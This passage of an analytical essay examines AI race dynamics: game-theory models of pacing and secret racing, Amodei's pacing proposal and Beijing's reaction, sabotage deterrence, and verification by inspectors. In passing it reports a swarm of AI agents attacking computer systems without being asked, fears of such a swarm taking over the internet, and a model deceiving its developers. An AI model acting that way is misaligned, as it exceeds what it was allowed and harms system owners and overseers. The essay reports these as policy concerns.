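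In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

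The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their risk tolerance did not predict their choices. The claim in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

In that analysis, players mostly responded to each other's choices. When two players were level, the odds that one who had just played safe would now choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored how players had begun. But among players who had just made an unsafe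 choice while their opponent played safe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes it. It also didn't test concealment, because players always saw each other's progress, choices and accumulated risk. If people copy recklessness they can see, hiding it might stop it from spreading, but they might also assume the worst about a rival they can't see. Finding out would require a version of the game with hidden moves.

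The danger in the game also fell only on the reckless winner, which lost its own money. An AI disaster would hurt careful competitors and everybody else too.

### Why slowing down requires seeing the rival

Rivals that watch each other over time can each agree to be careful for as long as the other is, which they can't do if they choose a safety level only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether two companies that care only about profit would keep to such an agreement, and what happens to it when they can hide their best models.

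Each company chooses how fast to improve its AI at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the best AI in use is no more advanced than this knowledge can make safe. Once it is more advanced than that, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this by pacing, which means improving their AI only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

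A company's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's improves. The company discounts future profits at a rate *r*. A rival sees a new model only when the company releases it, after a deployment lag *L*.

The companies can deter each other from racing with a threat. Each paces as long as it can tell from its rival's released models that the rival is pacing too. If it ever sees a model too good for a company that is pacing, it races from then on. In this theoretical model, the alarmed response that a leader hopes to avoid by hiding its lead is what discourages companies from taking a secret lead. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival starts racing.

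Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and that going past the safety threshold brings a constant hazard, or rate of disaster, of 0.8. With starting profits set to 1, pacing is worth

1 / (3 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) = 0.4

A company that starts racing in secret gains in two ways. Until its rival finds out, it is improving twice as fast as the rival. Afterwards both race, but it keeps the lead it has built. Racing in secret is worth

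0.4348 − 0.0776*e*^(−2.3*L*)

This rises from 0.357 with no lag to 0.427 with a lag of 1, which is enough to make cheating the better option. Cheating and pacing are equally good at a lag of about 0.35, which Fudenberg and Koh call *L**. If companies take longer than that to release their models, each would rather cheat, and pacing collapses.

At other levels of risk, the lag makes no difference. The table gives the value of racing in secret with three different hazards, both when the rival notices immediately and starts racing and when it never notices. Pacing is worth 0.4 in every case.

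| Hazard | Rival notices at once | Rival never notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 |

When the hazard is 0.3, racing beats pacing even if the rival responds immediately, so openness can't keep the companies pacing. When the hazard is 1.2, racing is worse than pacing even if the rival never responds, because a company that races is too likely to destroy its own profits. Each company can then trust its rival to pace without seeing its internal models. Pacing depends on how soon each company can see what the other has built only at intermediate hazards, from 0.5 to 1 in this example.

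The lower limit of 0.5 is the extra growth in profits that the companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. They race whenever that extra growth exceeds the hazard. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year, so companies that accept any risk below that are not protecting the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to other people.

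These numbers only illustrate the method, and the result that matters is the direction of the effect. If the unit were a year, an *L** of 0.35 would be about four months, but a discount rate of 3 would make a dollar next year worth 5 cents today, and a real company is far more patient than that.

Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by waiting for it. But even with very rapid safety research, companies may still race at any lag if each expects the other to. Transparency can therefore make restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee it.

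The model is too optimistic in assuming that an AI system poses no risk, and earns nothing, until its developer releases it. Unreleased systems have already caused serious incidents, and companies use them to speed up their own research. A company that races in private can therefore endanger everyone during the lag as well as after it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a related paper from the same year, the two economists study a research race in which stopping is permanent. They focus on how fast rivals can monitor each other and whether each believes the other is rational. The difference in the rules matters for AI because a company that pauses can start again. If stopping were permanent, it couldn't threaten to resume when its rival cheated.

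Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators like those METR now has at Anthropic. This assumes that the information reaches the rival, or that the rival trusts the evaluator to raise the alarm.

### Asking China to slow down too

Trust is the weak point in the most prominent proposal to pace AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in favour of it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities, and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support.

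Amodei gave two main reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

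Amodei's plan has three steps, which countries and companies could take in a different order. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its competitors did.

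Another proposal in the essay was for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. According to the essay, a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, though worldwide pacing would require China's cooperation.

Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. A foreign ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all countries should work together on AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

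The objection is serious, even though Chinese officials have an interest in portraying export controls as aggression. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which did not make the American position more reassuring.

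Beijing would have more reason for suspicion if American companies slowed only their public releases. The Substack essay *America First* suggests that this might be an advantage for the United States, because foreign developers would have less to learn from while American companies could keep advancing internally and preserve their lead. The essay calls this speculation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects slower American progress to slow China down, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

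But a Chinese official could easily read a slowdown in releases as a way of hiding a growing lead. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the deployment lag would get longer just when the United States was asking China to believe in its restraint. China might respond by racing, even if the American companies really had slowed down.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. But the two governments can't use the hotline to verify that nobody is racing in secret.

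Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly because it would signal to China that the United States was serious. A pause could be more convincing than a slowdown because the United States would give up more and the pause may be easier to check. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he favors resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down. But a pause would be a weak signal if China thought the work was continuing elsewhere.

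### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Rivals that don't trust each other could also rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and cyberattacks, and in the extreme case attack data centres.

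Nuclear deterrence can survive a surprise attack, because the victim can retaliate with weapons hidden in submarines or silos. But a laggard has to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished, because afterwards the leader might be able to defend itself against any attack the laggard could make. The laggard therefore needs to know about the project in time.

Suppose a successful project would be worth 100 to the state that runs it, and sabotage would cost that state 40. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of discovering the project in time, starting it is worth

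0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 40 = −26

and the threat works. If secrecy lowers the rival's chance to 60 percent, the project is worth 16 and the state goes ahead. The threat deters this state only if the chance of discovery is above 71 percent.

A laggard can see a big data centre by satellite, but it can't easily tell whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a model that could give its owner a decisive advantage. The laggard might attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. As with preventive war, a leader that hides its progress may provoke an attack it could have avoided by showing how little progress it had made.

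The threat also gives leaders a new reason for secrecy. A company that doesn't mind its rivals spending more may still want to hide a breakthrough from a foreign state that has promised to sabotage it. Scattering computers among many sites or putting them underground would protect them, but a rival would see it as preparation to seek dominance. A policy of sabotage could therefore reduce the openness it depends on. If Kokotajlo is right that China will find out what American companies are doing anyway, the threat is more workable, but then trying to hide a lead wouldn't help the leader.

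### Using a hidden lead for safety work

The best argument for concealment is that it could give a careful leader time. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and wants to spend six months making its new model safe before using it to build the next one. If the model stays secret, the company will still be three months ahead when it finishes. But if news of the model leads a rival to spend much more and catch up in five months, the company has to cut its safety work short or give up its lead. Hiding the model would also spare both companies the cost of a race.

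Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't use a lead this way, because safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever they do. A real company can move researchers and computers from making AI more capable to making it safer, and a more capable model may help more with that work. The models with disaster risk therefore leave out an important possible benefit of a hidden lead.

Hiding a lead makes the race safer only if the company spends the time it gains on safety. Nobody outside the company could check whether it did, and a company whose model speeds up its research would have a strong incentive to use it to get further ahead. The company would also be studying its most dangerous model without help from outside researchers, who might notice problems that its own staff had missed or had reason to play down.

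The lead may also be too short. Anthropic, in its *2028* scenarios for the United States and China, argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also help in safety talks with Chinese experts. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American models on sale, though unreleased American models may be further ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead could provide. If he is right, a hidden lead could at best postpone the problem, and only an agreement with China could solve it.

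Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider performance gap between rivals increases the danger if they are bitter enemies and reduces it if they aren't. Hiding a lead to let it grow would therefore be a bad idea when the rivals are bitter enemies.

Even a leader that uses its time perfectly makes only its own models safe, and a rival may reach the same abilities a few months later without taking the same precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each competitor then benefits less from its own caution. The leader could reduce this danger by sharing what it has learned about safety, but a detailed warning about how a model deceives its developers may reveal that the leader has such a model.

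Rivals may be able to get some benefits of both secrecy and openness. To keep to a pacing agreement, a company needs to know whether its rival has broken it, but doesn't need to know exactly how good the rival's best model is. An inspector could therefore report only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit. Two close rivals would then not learn how close they were, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge makes them reckless.

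The inspector would have to see much more than they reported. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The agreement relies on verification because the two countries don't trust each other, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information. METR already does similar work inside American companies, but it is American, so Beijing would probably want its own inspectors. Each government would then have to decide whether admitting an inspector who might steal its methods was less dangerous than not knowing what its rival was doing.
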